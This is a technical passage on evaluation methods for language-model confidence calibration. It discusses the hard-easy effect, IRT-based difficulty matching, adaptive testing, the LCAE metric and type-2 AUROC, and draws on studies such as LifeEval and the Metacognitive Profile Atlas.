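The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a life-expectancy task that Michael and colleagues built for a preregistered study, whose analysis plan they published in advance. Eleven models answered up to 808 questions each, with a margin of error of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years around the guessed age at death. Widening the margin makes a question easier without changing anything else about it. With a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2%, far above the true chance of success of 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5%, below the true chance of 92.0%. The chance of success therefore rose by 82 percentage points from the narrowest margin to the widest, while confidence rose by only 46.

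The effect was much stronger in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which they defined as one minus the chance that the best possible guess would succeed. A slope of 0 means the gap between confidence and success is the same on hard and easy questions. A slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all, provided the model's guesses are close to the best possible. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models, and ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3. An evaluator therefore can't remove the effect by subtracting the same difficulty correction from every model's score.

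Some of the models had probably memorised the official life tables. A separate judge model found strong evidence of this in 22% of all responses and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among responses with no such evidence, the average slopes were nearly the same as before, at 0.20 and 0.73. GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41, but only 36 of its responses remained, and only 45 of DeepSeek-R1's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 such responses and its slope stayed at 0.18, so memorisation is not the only reason for a low slope.

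*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found a similar pattern with exam questions. Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o took ten-question quizzes in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, and estimated how many answers they had got right. Between high-school biology and expert chemistry, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 39%, while its estimate fell from 100% to 69%. When a separate prompt asked only for the estimate, it fell from 99% to 51%, so the size of the effect also depends on how the evaluator asks. The paper concludes that models respond less to difficulty than people do, but the comparison is approximate because the human figures come from a 2008 experiment whose questions were not available to give to the models.

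### How much of the effect is an artefact

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the hard-easy effect reveals anything about the mind. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that researchers had paid too little attention to scale-end effects, linear dependency and regression effects. Scale ends matter because a respondent who is always right cannot be overconfident, and one who is always wrong cannot be underconfident. Linear dependency arises because accuracy is part of the overconfidence score, so lucky answers raise accuracy and lower measured overconfidence. Regression effects arise because the lowest quiz scores are partly due to bad luck.

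Luck alone can produce the effect, even in a perfectly calibrated model that knows and reports its exact chance of success. Suppose such a model takes many 15-question quizzes, and its chance of success varies from quiz to quiz according to a Beta(12, 3) distribution (mean 0.80, standard deviation 0.10). On quizzes where it scores 60%, its true chance averages 70%, so it looks overconfident by 10 points. On quizzes where it scores 100%, its true chance averages 90%, so it looks underconfident by 10 points.

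Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. A line of algebra makes this less surprising. Across question sets,

cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

The right-hand side is negative unless average confidence rises by at least one point for every point of accuracy. Confidence will rise by less than that if there is any noise in the scores, or if the model's reported confidence changes less than its accuracy does. We therefore learn little about a language model by finding a hard-easy effect in it.

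LifeEval is stronger evidence than most because its success probabilities come from life tables, so luck in the answers doesn't affect them. The limits of the scale may still account for some of the overconfidence at the one-year margin, where a report can be too low by at most about 10 points. But they can't explain why the slope was 0.05 for one model and 1.00 for another on the same questions. Those two models do respond differently to difficulty, although memorised tables may have helped the model with the 0.05 slope.

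### Choosing a measure of difficulty

School level is a poor guide to how difficult a question is for a language model. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt correctly answered 96% of the college biology questions but only 72% of the high-school physics questions. An evaluator who used school level to match question sets could therefore end up with sets that differ widely in difficulty for the model.

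A simple alternative measure of difficulty is the share of other models that fail an item. Bao and colleagues used eight models to compute it for 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. They left out the model under study each time, and an evaluator comparing two models should leave out both. If every reference model has answered every item, this error rate ranks the items in the same order as Rasch difficulties fitted to the same answers. It is coarse, though, since seven reference models allow only eight different values.

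The measure agreed moderately with difficulty labels derived from people. With all eight models, the rank correlation was 0.354 on HARP (95% interval 0.28 to 0.43) and 0.535 on E2H-AMC (0.47 to 0.60). Bao and colleagues also split the models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the groups' rankings of the problems. The median correlation between groups was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC. From these figures, the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how reliability changes with test length, gives reliabilities of roughly 0.63 and 0.90 for all eight models. Correcting for that unreliability would raise the correlations with human labels only to about 0.44 and 0.56. Unless the human labels are very noisy, people and models differ somewhat in which problems they find hard.

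Bao and colleagues then checked how well various signs of a model's uncertainty correlate with this difficulty. The table gives average rank correlations, first for all problems and then for only those the model solved.

| Signal | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, solved | E2H-AMC, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across seven rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Spread of answers over repeated runs | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
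| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty about each next word | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Explicit reports did worse than the first three signals. Numerical confidence reached 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC, while confidence expressed in words reached 0.29 and 0.34. Asking the model to rate the problem's difficulty from 1 to 5 did somewhat better, with 0.47 and 0.39.

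In a study of confidence, these signals are unsuitable as the difficulty measure, even when no other models' answers are available. Matching on one of them removes part of the difference in confidence that the study is meant to measure. The signals are also too weak for choosing individual items, since a rank correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variance in the difficulty ranks.

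Items that mislead respondents need separate treatment, however difficulty is measured. Koriat (2018) analysed 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers, and found that confidence rose with the size of the majority choosing an answer, even when that answer was wrong. Language models may behave similarly. A model that passes a two-option item 20% of the time picks the wrong option in four runs out of five, which suggests that it is mistaken rather than guessing. Putting such items in the same set as four-option items with P = 0.25, where the model may simply be guessing, would mix two different reasons for a low success rate.

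### Equal difficulty or equal chance of success

An evaluator can give every model the same difficulty or give each model the same chance of success.

The evaluator gives all models the same items, chosen so that difficulty b has the same distribution in each condition. For example, each of 60 medical questions can be paired with a legal question that has nearly the same b and a. This rules out general difficulty as the reason a model abstains more on the medical questions. But equal b doesn't guarantee equal P for a particular model, since one trained heavily on medical text may have a higher P on the medical questions than on their legal partners. Models of unequal ability also still differ in P on every item, so this design can't show whether they report confidence by different rules.

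To equalise the chance of success, the evaluator solves the two-parameter formula for difficulty:

b = θ − logit(p) / a

where p is the target probability and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a 70% target the logit is 0.85. With a = 1, a model at θ = 1 needs items with b of about 0.15, and a model at θ = 0 needs items at about −0.85. With a = 2, the difficulties move closer to the models' abilities, to 0.58 and −0.42.

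Guessing raises the item difficulty needed for a 70% success rate. If the item has four options and a guessing floor of 0.25, the logistic part of the curve must equal (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, whose logit is 0.41. For the model at θ = 1, the item's difficulty should therefore be b = 0.59. If an evaluator ignored the floor and chose b = 0.15, the success rate would be about 78%.

If the estimates are right, this design rules out P as the reason for a difference in confidence or abstention. A single target shows each model's confidence only at that level of P, so the evaluator needs several targets to measure how confidence changes with P. For targets of 50%, 70% and 90%, with a = 1, the model at θ = 1 needs questions with difficulties of 1.00, 0.15 and −1.20, and the model at θ = 0 needs each difficulty to be one unit lower.

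An error in a model's estimated θ affects every item in its set in the same direction, so adding items doesn't average it out. If the estimate is too high or too low by 0.22, the standard error from a 100-item test, the true success rate on a set built for 70% will be about 65% or 74%. The evaluator can detect larger errors by checking the model's pass rate on the finished set, which has a standard error of about three points with 200 items.

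### Adaptive tests

Adaptive testing is meant to measure ability with few items, but it also nearly equalises the chance of success. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted a two-parameter model to 102 language models' results on each of six benchmarks. To test a new language model, the program picks the most informative item at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. For a given discrimination, an item is most informative when the chance of success is even, so weaker models get easier items, and most models soon face items they pass about half the time.

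Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive item selection on six models at many points during training. In one test, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random items scored by accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with the item response model reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, adaptive selection made hardly any further difference (8.3 against 8.4).

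Adaptive selection also avoids most faulty items, because they tend to have low discrimination and so carry little information. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. This helps confidence studies, because wrong answer keys make strong models look overconfident.

But the success probabilities are only nearly equal. An item with a = 2 that is one unit too easy for a model has information of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly matched item with a = 1. The program will choose the steeper item, which the model passes 88% of the time. Some of that steepness may be estimation error, which would make the fitted P wrong too. For a study of confidence, the evaluator can instead estimate θ with an adaptive test and then choose fresh items whose fitted P is closest to the target. Fresh items also keep lucky answers on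 the ability test from affecting the confidence results.

Neither procedure works for a model stronger than every model in the calibration table. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of the fitted models solved an item, it gets effectively the maximum difficulty. A new model may solve some of these items easily and be unable to solve others, and the evaluator can't tell which from the fitted P.

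### Selecting on noisy pass rates

Instead of using a fitted P, an evaluator can run a model ten times on every item and keep the ones it passes five times, but regression to the mean usually makes the P of the resulting set differ from 0.50. Suppose a strong model's true pass rates follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.80. Many of the items it passed five times are ones it usually passes but failed more often than usual in those ten runs by chance. If the evaluator runs the selected items again, the model will pass them about 65% of the time.

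For a Beta(α, β) distribution and k passes in n runs, the expected rate on new runs is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The table shows the results of applying this to the strong model and to a weak model whose pass rates follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution, with a mean of 0.20.

| Passes in the first 10 runs | Strong model, expected rate on new runs | Weak model, expected rate on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
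| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The two models' real chances of success differ by 30 points even when the questions are chosen so that each model passed five times out of ten. If both report those chances accurately, the strong model will state 65% confidence and the weak one 35%. An analyst who believes that P is 0.50 for both will conclude that the strong model is overconfident and the weak one underconfident, although both are calibrated. The same error can create an apparent hard-easy effect within the strong model. It will seem overconfident on these questions but underconfident on those it passed ten times out of ten, where an accurate report of 90% will look ten points too low.

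The remedy is to use the first ten runs only to choose items, then run the chosen items again and take both the pass rate and the confidence reports from the new runs. The new runs won't make the two models equally likely to pass, but they will show that the pass rates are 0.65 and 0.35. The evaluator can then try other cut-offs and check the result on further runs. Using more runs to select items also helps. For the strong model, items passed in 50 of 100 runs have an expected pass rate of 0.53.

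Fitted difficulties regress toward the mean in the same way. Suppose true difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a table of 20 models gives each estimate a standard error of 0.50. Items with an estimated difficulty of 2 then have a true difficulty of about 1.6 on average, and a model with θ = 2 passes them 60% of the time instead of the predicted 50%. A suitable prior on difficulty corrects for this. Without one, the evaluator can choose items using half of the reference models and estimate their difficulties from the other half.

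### What matching costs

Matching can leave few usable items. If an evaluator has a bank of 1,000 Rasch items whose difficulties are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and accepts any item with a P between 0.65 and 0.75, about 190 items qualify for a model at θ = 1, about 130 for one at θ = 0, and only about 20 for one at θ = 3. With 20 items, the observed pass rate has a standard error of ten points, so the evaluator can hardly check whether the set has the intended difficulty. Selecting on repeated runs can leave even fewer items. The strong model in the previous example would pass only three or four items in a thousand exactly twice in ten runs, the count that corresponds to a true rate of 0.50.

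Unusable answers further reduce the number of questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut their set of logic questions from 230 to 86. The questions came from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. If the discarded questions were mostly long or difficult, the remaining set is easier than the original.

A narrow band of P also limits the conclusions to that range, because a model that is well calibrated at 70% may be badly overconfident at 20%. Within a band from 0.65 to 0.75, the two hypothetical models' reporting rule changes confidence by only two or three points, which a small study would probably miss. Three narrow bands at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 are more informative than one band with three times as many items as each.

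Question sets matched for difficulty may still differ in topic or format, which can affect confidence more than difficulty does. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 36% of the LSAT logic questions correctly with an average confidence of 86%, and 93% of the SAT reading questions with an average confidence of 79%. It was more confident on the set where it did far worse, the opposite of what difficulty alone would produce. An evaluator who matched a strong model's logic puzzles with a weak model's reading questions could therefore find a large difference in confidence that comes from the questions rather than the models.

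To prevent this, the evaluator can match items within each subject and answer format, then compare the finished sets on question length, number of options and position of the correct answer. The evaluator can also give both models both sets. At a 70% target, the model at θ = 1 passes the weaker model's items 86% of the time, and the model at θ = 0 passes the stronger model's items 46% of the time. If both models report unusually high confidence on one set given their chances of passing its items, the set's content is probably the cause. LifeEval avoids the problem by changing only the margin of error, but difficulty is this simple to control in few subjects. When a bank has too few items for close matching, the analyst can keep them all and adjust for P by regression instead.

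## Measuring confidence at a given ability

An evaluator who has a success probability P for every respondent and item can compare stated confidence with P instead of with right-or-wrong marks. Psychologists first made this comparison for people. *A Study of Confidence and Accuracy Using the Rasch Modeling Procedures* (Paek, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compares students' confidence with their accuracy on English tests. *Applying the Paek et al. method for calculating over- and under-confidence* (Batty, 2013) works through the calculation for 199 Japanese learners of English, who each chose "speak", "talk", "say" or "tell" to fill the gap in 20 sentences and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3.

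### Confidence against the Rasch curve

The method compares two probabilities for each item at each level of ability. The objective probability is P from the fitted Rasch model. The subjective probability is the average confidence rating from learners of that ability, divided by 3. The item discrepancy index is the difference between the two, averaged over all the learners. Paek and colleagues treat an index above 0.10 as large overconfidence and one between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Averaging the index over the items gives a figure for the whole test, which was 10.26% overconfidence for Batty's learners. The five "talk" items showed the most overconfidence, with indices between 0.23 and 0.48.

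Dividing by 3 turns the lowest rating, "not confident", into a probability of 0.33. If the lowest rating counted as 0 and the highest as 1, the learners would appear underconfident instead of overconfident unless their average rating was above about 2.4. A language model can avoid this problem by stating a probability directly, but an evaluator who uses a scale of words still has to convert the words to numbers.

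The Rasch model also contributes less to these indices than it seems to. Under joint estimation, each respondent's fitted success probabilities add up to its number of right answers, and each item's add up to the number of respondents who passed it. The item index is therefore average confidence minus the item's pass rate, and the figure for the whole test is the usual measure of overconfidence, mean confidence minus mean accuracy. For the two hypothetical models from the beginning, this measure would again give 0.15 for A and 0.30 for B, although both follow the same reporting rule.

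The Rasch model also shows how the discrepancy changes with ability. Batty plots both probabilities against ability and finds that weaker learners tended to be overconfident and stronger ones underconfident. But the plot can mislead if the curve is wrong. On the item with the largest index, 0.48, confidence was about the same at every ability while the Rasch curve rose steeply. The gap seemed to shrink with ability only because the Rasch curve did not fit this item. When Batty refitted the data with the two-parameter model, the item's discrimination was only 0.08, so learners of all abilities had nearly the same chance of getting it right.

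The method also averages the confidence of equally able respondents, which removes the differences between language models that the evaluator wants to study. *Rasch modeling of accuracy and confidence measures from cognitive tests* (Paek, Lee and colleagues, 2013) also estimates how strongly confidence and accuracy are associated after correcting for measurement error. This association also describes a group of respondents, whereas a study of individual models needs an equation for each respondent.

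### Bias and sensitivity

A simple equation relates a respondent's stated confidence c on an item to its chance of success:

logit(c) = κ + λ · logit(P) + u + ε

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the constant κ is the respondent's confidence bias, and λ is its confidence sensitivity. The term u is private item knowledge, meaning anything the respondent knows about its chances on this item that the fitted P leaves out, and ε is noise. A respondent whose reports always equal P has κ = 0 and λ = 1, with no private knowledge or noise.

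We can fit this to the reporting rule that A and B share, which turns chances of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 into reports of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The best-fitting line has κ = 1.42 and λ = 0.36 for both models, and reproduces all four reports to within one percentage point. A κ of 1.42 means that a respondent with an even chance of success states about 81% confidence. A λ of 0.36 means that its confidence moves only about a third as far as P does on the logit scale. The rule gives overconfident reports when P is below about 0.90 and underconfident reports when P is above that.

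Fitting the line separately to each model's three items gives λ = 0.41 for A and 0.32 for B. The estimates differ because the rule is slightly curved on the logit scale and A's items cover a higher range of P. An analyst should therefore compare respondents over the same range of P, or fit a curve instead of a line.

The value of κ gives the bias only at P = 0.50. If two respondents differ in λ, which one is more confident can depend on the item. For example, a respondent with κ = 1.0 and λ = 0.8 states less confidence than A and B when P is below about 0.72, and more when P is above that. Reporting each respondent's expected confidence at several values of P is then clearer than ranking them by κ.

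Reports of 0% and 100% have no finite logit. Analysts often replace 100% with a slightly lower number, but the result depends on which number they choose. The logit of 99% is 4.6 and the logit of 99.9% is 6.9, so if a model states 100% on a third of the items, choosing one over the other changes its average logit by 0.77, more than half of A's bias. An ordered-category model avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the reports. It treats them as steps on a scale and estimates how high the underlying confidence must be to reach each step.

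Errors in P cause a less visible problem by making a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers items whose logit(P) has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the estimates of logit(P) have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted λ will be about 0.80 instead of 1, and the fitted κ about 0.20 instead of 0, so the model will seem to have both a hard-easy effect and an upward bias. A calibrated model with a mean logit of −1 would get a κ of −0.20, so stronger models will appear to have more upward bias even if all of them are calibrated. The analyst can prevent this by estimating ability, difficulty and the reporting line together, or by repeating the fit on many draws from the Bayesian model of P and correcting λ for the known error.

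Private knowledge and noise both appear as scatter around the line. The analyst can tell them apart by checking whether the scatter predicts success. If, at the same P, the model is right more often when its confidence is above the line than when it is below, the model has some private knowledge or the fitted P does not account for something about the items. If the scatter is unrelated to success, it is noise.

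### Scoring reports against the fitted chance of error

Chen and colleagues use a single score instead of a line. In their medical study, they showed each model a question with its own earlier answer and asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. They call the score Latent Confidence Alignment Error (LCAE). For a respondent answering Q items,

LCAE = −(1/Q) Σ [e · ln(ĉ) + (1 − e) · ln(1 − ĉ)]

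where e = 1 − P is the chance of error from the Rasch model and ĉ is the chance of error that the respondent states. Lower is better.

They estimated ability and difficulty from all five prompting styles but collected these reports only under the standard prompt. There were four conditions. In the first, the baseline, the model saw the question and its answer. In the second, it also saw the item's error rate, which is the average of e over all evaluated respondents. In the third, it could choose to reflect on the answer in three structured steps. The fourth combined the error rate with reflection. The table gives the results for the seven most able models.

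| Language model | Ability | Baseline | Reflection | Error rate shown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.45 | 4.13 | 5.87 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
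| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.23 |

Across the 20 models, showing the error rate lowered LCAE by 0.67 compared with the baseline, and combining it with reflection lowered LCAE by 0.83. The 0.16 difference between those conditions was not significant, and neither was the effect of reflection alone. Ability did not change significantly in any condition. Chen and colleagues conclude that models of similar ability differ greatly in how well they assess themselves, and that information about difficulty helps them more than reflection does.

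The formula's lowest possible value depends on P, a weakness that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. A perfect report scores 0.69 on an item with P = 0.50 and 0.33 on an item with P = 0.90. A model with P = 0.90 that states a 30% chance of error, three times the true figure, scores 0.44, which is better than a perfect report at P = 0.50. LCAE therefore still depends on ability as well as on how accurately the model reports its confidence. Subtracting each item's lowest possible value fixes this, because an accurate report then scores zero whatever P is.

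A respondent that states a 50% chance of error on every item scores 0.69, regardless of its ability or the items' difficulty. That is better than all 28 scores in the table, although such reports contain no information. High scores come mostly from extreme reports. If e were 0.50 on every item, a model would have to state an error probability of about 0.03% each time to reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.13. Models rarely state such numbers, so the likelier cause is several reports of exactly zero. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, the size of the score would then depend on which small number the software substitutes for zero.

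The improvement from showing the error rate is also hard to interpret, because the error rate is close to the target. For a respondent of average ability, copying it gives almost exactly e. Copying also works well for a respondent one unit above average. On an item where the error rate is 0.50, that respondent's e is 0.27, and copying scores 0.69 when the best possible score is 0.58. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate comes from the same models they evaluate, which may bias the result. Taking it from other models would not remove the problem, since difficulty is half of what determines e. A fairer test would compare each model with a program that repeats the error rate it is shown.

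Finally, LCAE, like any comparison of single reports with a fitted P, gives a worse score to a model whose reports distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If P is 0.70 on every item, a model that states a 1% chance of error on its right answers and 99% on its wrong ones scores 1.94, which is worse than the 0.61 for a model that states 30% every time. This matters particularly here because Chen and colleagues asked models about answers they had already given, and ran them at temperature zero, where a model tends to repeat the same answer to the same question.

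GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro report confidence differently, but LCAE alone cannot show whether Gemini's reports were unfounded or reflected information about which of its answers were right. That depends on whether language models have any private information about individual items.

### Whether models have private item knowledge

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models from seven developers for individuated metacognition, which they define as a model's ability to judge its own chances on an item, without attempting it, better than a signal shared by all models would allow. They used six benchmarks of between 421 and 1,000 questions each: SQuAD, MMLU-Pro, LegalBench, two sets of mathematics problems, and SciCode, which consists of scientific programming tasks. SQuAD is normally a reading test, but they removed the passages so that it tested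 general knowledge.

On every benchmark, before a model attempted an item, Moran and Whiting asked it whether it could solve the item. On all benchmarks except LegalBench, when a model answered correctly with the full context, they also asked whether it could have answered correctly without that context. The models answered yes or no.

Two models can agree perfectly about which items are harder and still have a low ordinary correlation between their yes-or-no answers, because they say yes at different rates. If one model says yes to 90% of the items and another to 30%, and the first says yes to every item that the second does, the correlation is only 0.22. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a continuous, normally distributed signal for every item and says yes when the signal passes the model's own threshold. In this example, the correlation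 between the two hidden signals is 1.

They then extracted factors from these correlations and compared them with factors from shuffled answers. On SQuAD, one factor explained about 55% of the variance in the models' confidence, so the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in their thresholds. MMLU-Pro and LegalBench also had a dominant factor, but several smaller ones remained. The mathematics and programming benchmarks had no single shared scale. Some of the correlation matrices for these benchmarks had negative eigenvalues, which a true correlation matrix cannot have, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

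On the reporting line, a higher κ means a lower threshold, because a respondent that says yes whenever its confidence exceeds 50% says yes to every item where logit(P) is above −κ/λ. These thresholds were fairly consistent for each model. The share of yes answers had a median correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of question types and benchmarks, and Google's Gemini models consistently said yes most often. That suggests a stable bias, but the shares are not adjusted for ability, and a more able model would be justified in saying yes more often.

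The shared signal was only a rough guide to actual difficulty. On SQuAD, an item's position on the confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with its position on the corresponding success factor. Among items where both the success rate and the share of yes answers were between 10% and 90%, the correlation fell to 0.23. On the other benchmarks, for questions asked in advance, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.19. Removing the extremes of a range lowers any correlation, which explains part of the fall. Halving the spread of one variable would by itself reduce 0.59 to 0.34.

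Moran and Whiting tested for private knowledge by comparing models in pairs. For each item, they noted whether one model said yes when the other said no, and whether one succeeded when the other failed. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well the difference in confidence predicted the difference in success. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on the other set of mathematics problems, which they call MathBench. The first two are small but larger than expected by chance.

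Differences in ability can produce such values without private knowledge, since a more able model may say yes more often and succeed more often. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, which holds θ roughly fixed, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench. Under the Rasch model, two equally able respondents have the same P on every item, so their difference in confidence could predict which one succeeds only through private knowledge.

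The exception on MathBench came from pairs that matched a model trained to reason step by step with one that was not. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, while pairs of models of the same type showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked through it and then reported the outcome. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, although they cite researchers who treat it as an ability to calibrate. Either way, a reasoning model's report may already depend on an attempt at the item, even if the confidence question came first, so P from a run without such an attempt may not be the right comparison.

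The models also predicted their own success worse than the group did. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked for the yes-or-no judgment 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of yes answers to predict whether the model was right. They compared this with the share of all the models that said yes, which was a better predictor in six cases and practically equal in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the model's own answers had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the group's. A simple formula based on surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as its length and the number of hedging words, beat the model's own answers on three of the six benchmarks. The reasoning therefore contained some information about success that the final yes or no left out.

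These results suggest that yes-or-no reports contain little private knowledge, but graded reports might contain more. A respondent with the reporting rule of A and B would say yes to any item with a P above about 2%. On most benchmarks it would say yes to everything, so its answers would not show whether it knows which items are harder, even though its numerical reports vary with P. Moran and Whiting also ran the main study at temperature zero, where a model that leans only slightly towards yes gives the same answer as one that is certain. They acknowledge both limits, but they did not test the assumption that the hidden signals are normally distributed. Each model also answered each item only once, and luck in single answers weakens any relationship with success, so the true τ among equally able models could be somewhat above zero.

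### Signal detection measures

Researchers who study confidence in people usually ask how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, which they call type-2 sensitivity. They call performance on the task itself type-1 performance. The most common measure of type-2 sensitivity, type-2 AUROC, is the area under the ROC curve when stated confidence is used to predict which answers are right. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

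This measure depends only on the order of the reports, so changing κ does not affect it. Neither does changing λ, as long as λ stays positive and the reports have no noise. A and B score 0.70 and 0.71 on their three items, which reflects the rule they share much better than the raw gap does.

Type-2 AUROC depends heavily on how much the items vary in difficulty. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which each item's chance of success was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An estimator that used only this chance, and no information about the particular answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83. The same estimator would reach only 0.58 if the chances ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, and 0.50 if every item had the same chance. A model can therefore seem able to detect its own mistakes merely because the benchmark mixes easy and hard items.

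AUROC is useful on a matched set, where P is the same for all items. Knowing the items' difficulty no longer helps there, so an AUROC above 0.50 suggests private knowledge. But fitted probabilities contain errors. If items with a fitted P of 0.70 have true values ranging from 0.60 to 0.80, a model that knows only their difficulty would still get an AUROC of 0.58. The evaluator can simulate the AUROC expected from such errors and check whether the observed value exceeds it.

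In two-choice tasks, type-2 AUROC also rises with type-1 performance. Signal detection theory measures performance by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the two kinds of stimulus on the observer's internal scale. An ideal observer with d′ = 1 gets 69% of its answers right and has a type-2 AUROC of 0.66. With d′ = 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80, even though the observer bases its confidence on all the information it has in both cases.

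Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) explains that an M-ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as it should be given the performance, and a value below 1 means it is less informative. A value above 1 means confidence is more informative than expected from the performance.

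*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ over AUROC whenever possible, particularly when task performance varies. It also notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of performance and confidence bias, which agrees with Rahnev's comparison of measures for people. Meta-d′ cannot always be computed, because many open-ended questions have no natural d′. For such cases, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses information theory to measure how much information confidence provides about correctness. The least accurate model it tested had the highest metacognitive information, so a more accurate model does not necessarily have more informative confidence.

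The largest comparison of language models by type-2 AUROC is Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026). It covers 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions in six subject groups, with confidence stated from 0 to 100 alongside each answer. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.75) and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science (both 0.66).

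Differences in average accuracy do not explain this order, since the applied questions had the lowest accuracy of the six groups. But a group's average accuracy does not show how widely its questions vary in difficulty. If the applied questions range from very easy to very hard while the formal ones are more alike, a model that judges difficulty equally well in both groups would have a higher AUROC on the applied questions. Cacioli accepts that the accuracy checks cannot rule out every effect of item composition. Comparing the groups on items with the same distribution of fitted P would show whether the spread of difficulty explains the order.

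The atlas also shows how a gain in ability can look like a gain in self-knowledge. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli examined 321 questions that the older model answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. The newer model answered 83% of them correctly. On the rest, confidence fell by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the AUROC gain therefore came from the newer model making fewer confident errors rather than getting better at recognising them.

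Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and confidence fell by 8 points on the questions both models got wrong. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring. But confidence also fell by 8 points on the questions that only Opus 4.1 got wrong. The equal drops fit greater sensitivity to difficulty (a higher λ) at least as well as they fit recognition of particular mistakes.

### How repeatable the reports are

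Estimates of κ and λ are useful for comparing models only if they stay about the same across repeated measurements. In the atlas, each model's overall AUROC was fairly repeatable. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the 33 models' values in one half had a correlation of 0.87 with their values in the other. The profile across the six subject groups was not repeatable, with a median correlation between halves of 0.16. Strong models make few errors, and a model typically made only 20 in a subject group. Testing whether a model is more confident in medicine than in law at the same P requires many more items per subject than the atlas had.

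A model's confidence reports on the same question can also vary between runs. Cacioli ran GLM-5 twice, three months apart, with the same prompt and settings. On the 598 questions common to both runs, the model's two answers were either both right or both wrong 98.5% of the time, but its confidence reports correlated at only 0.71. This noise does not bias λ, because confidence is the outcome in the equation, but it does lower AUROC and make private knowledge harder to detect.

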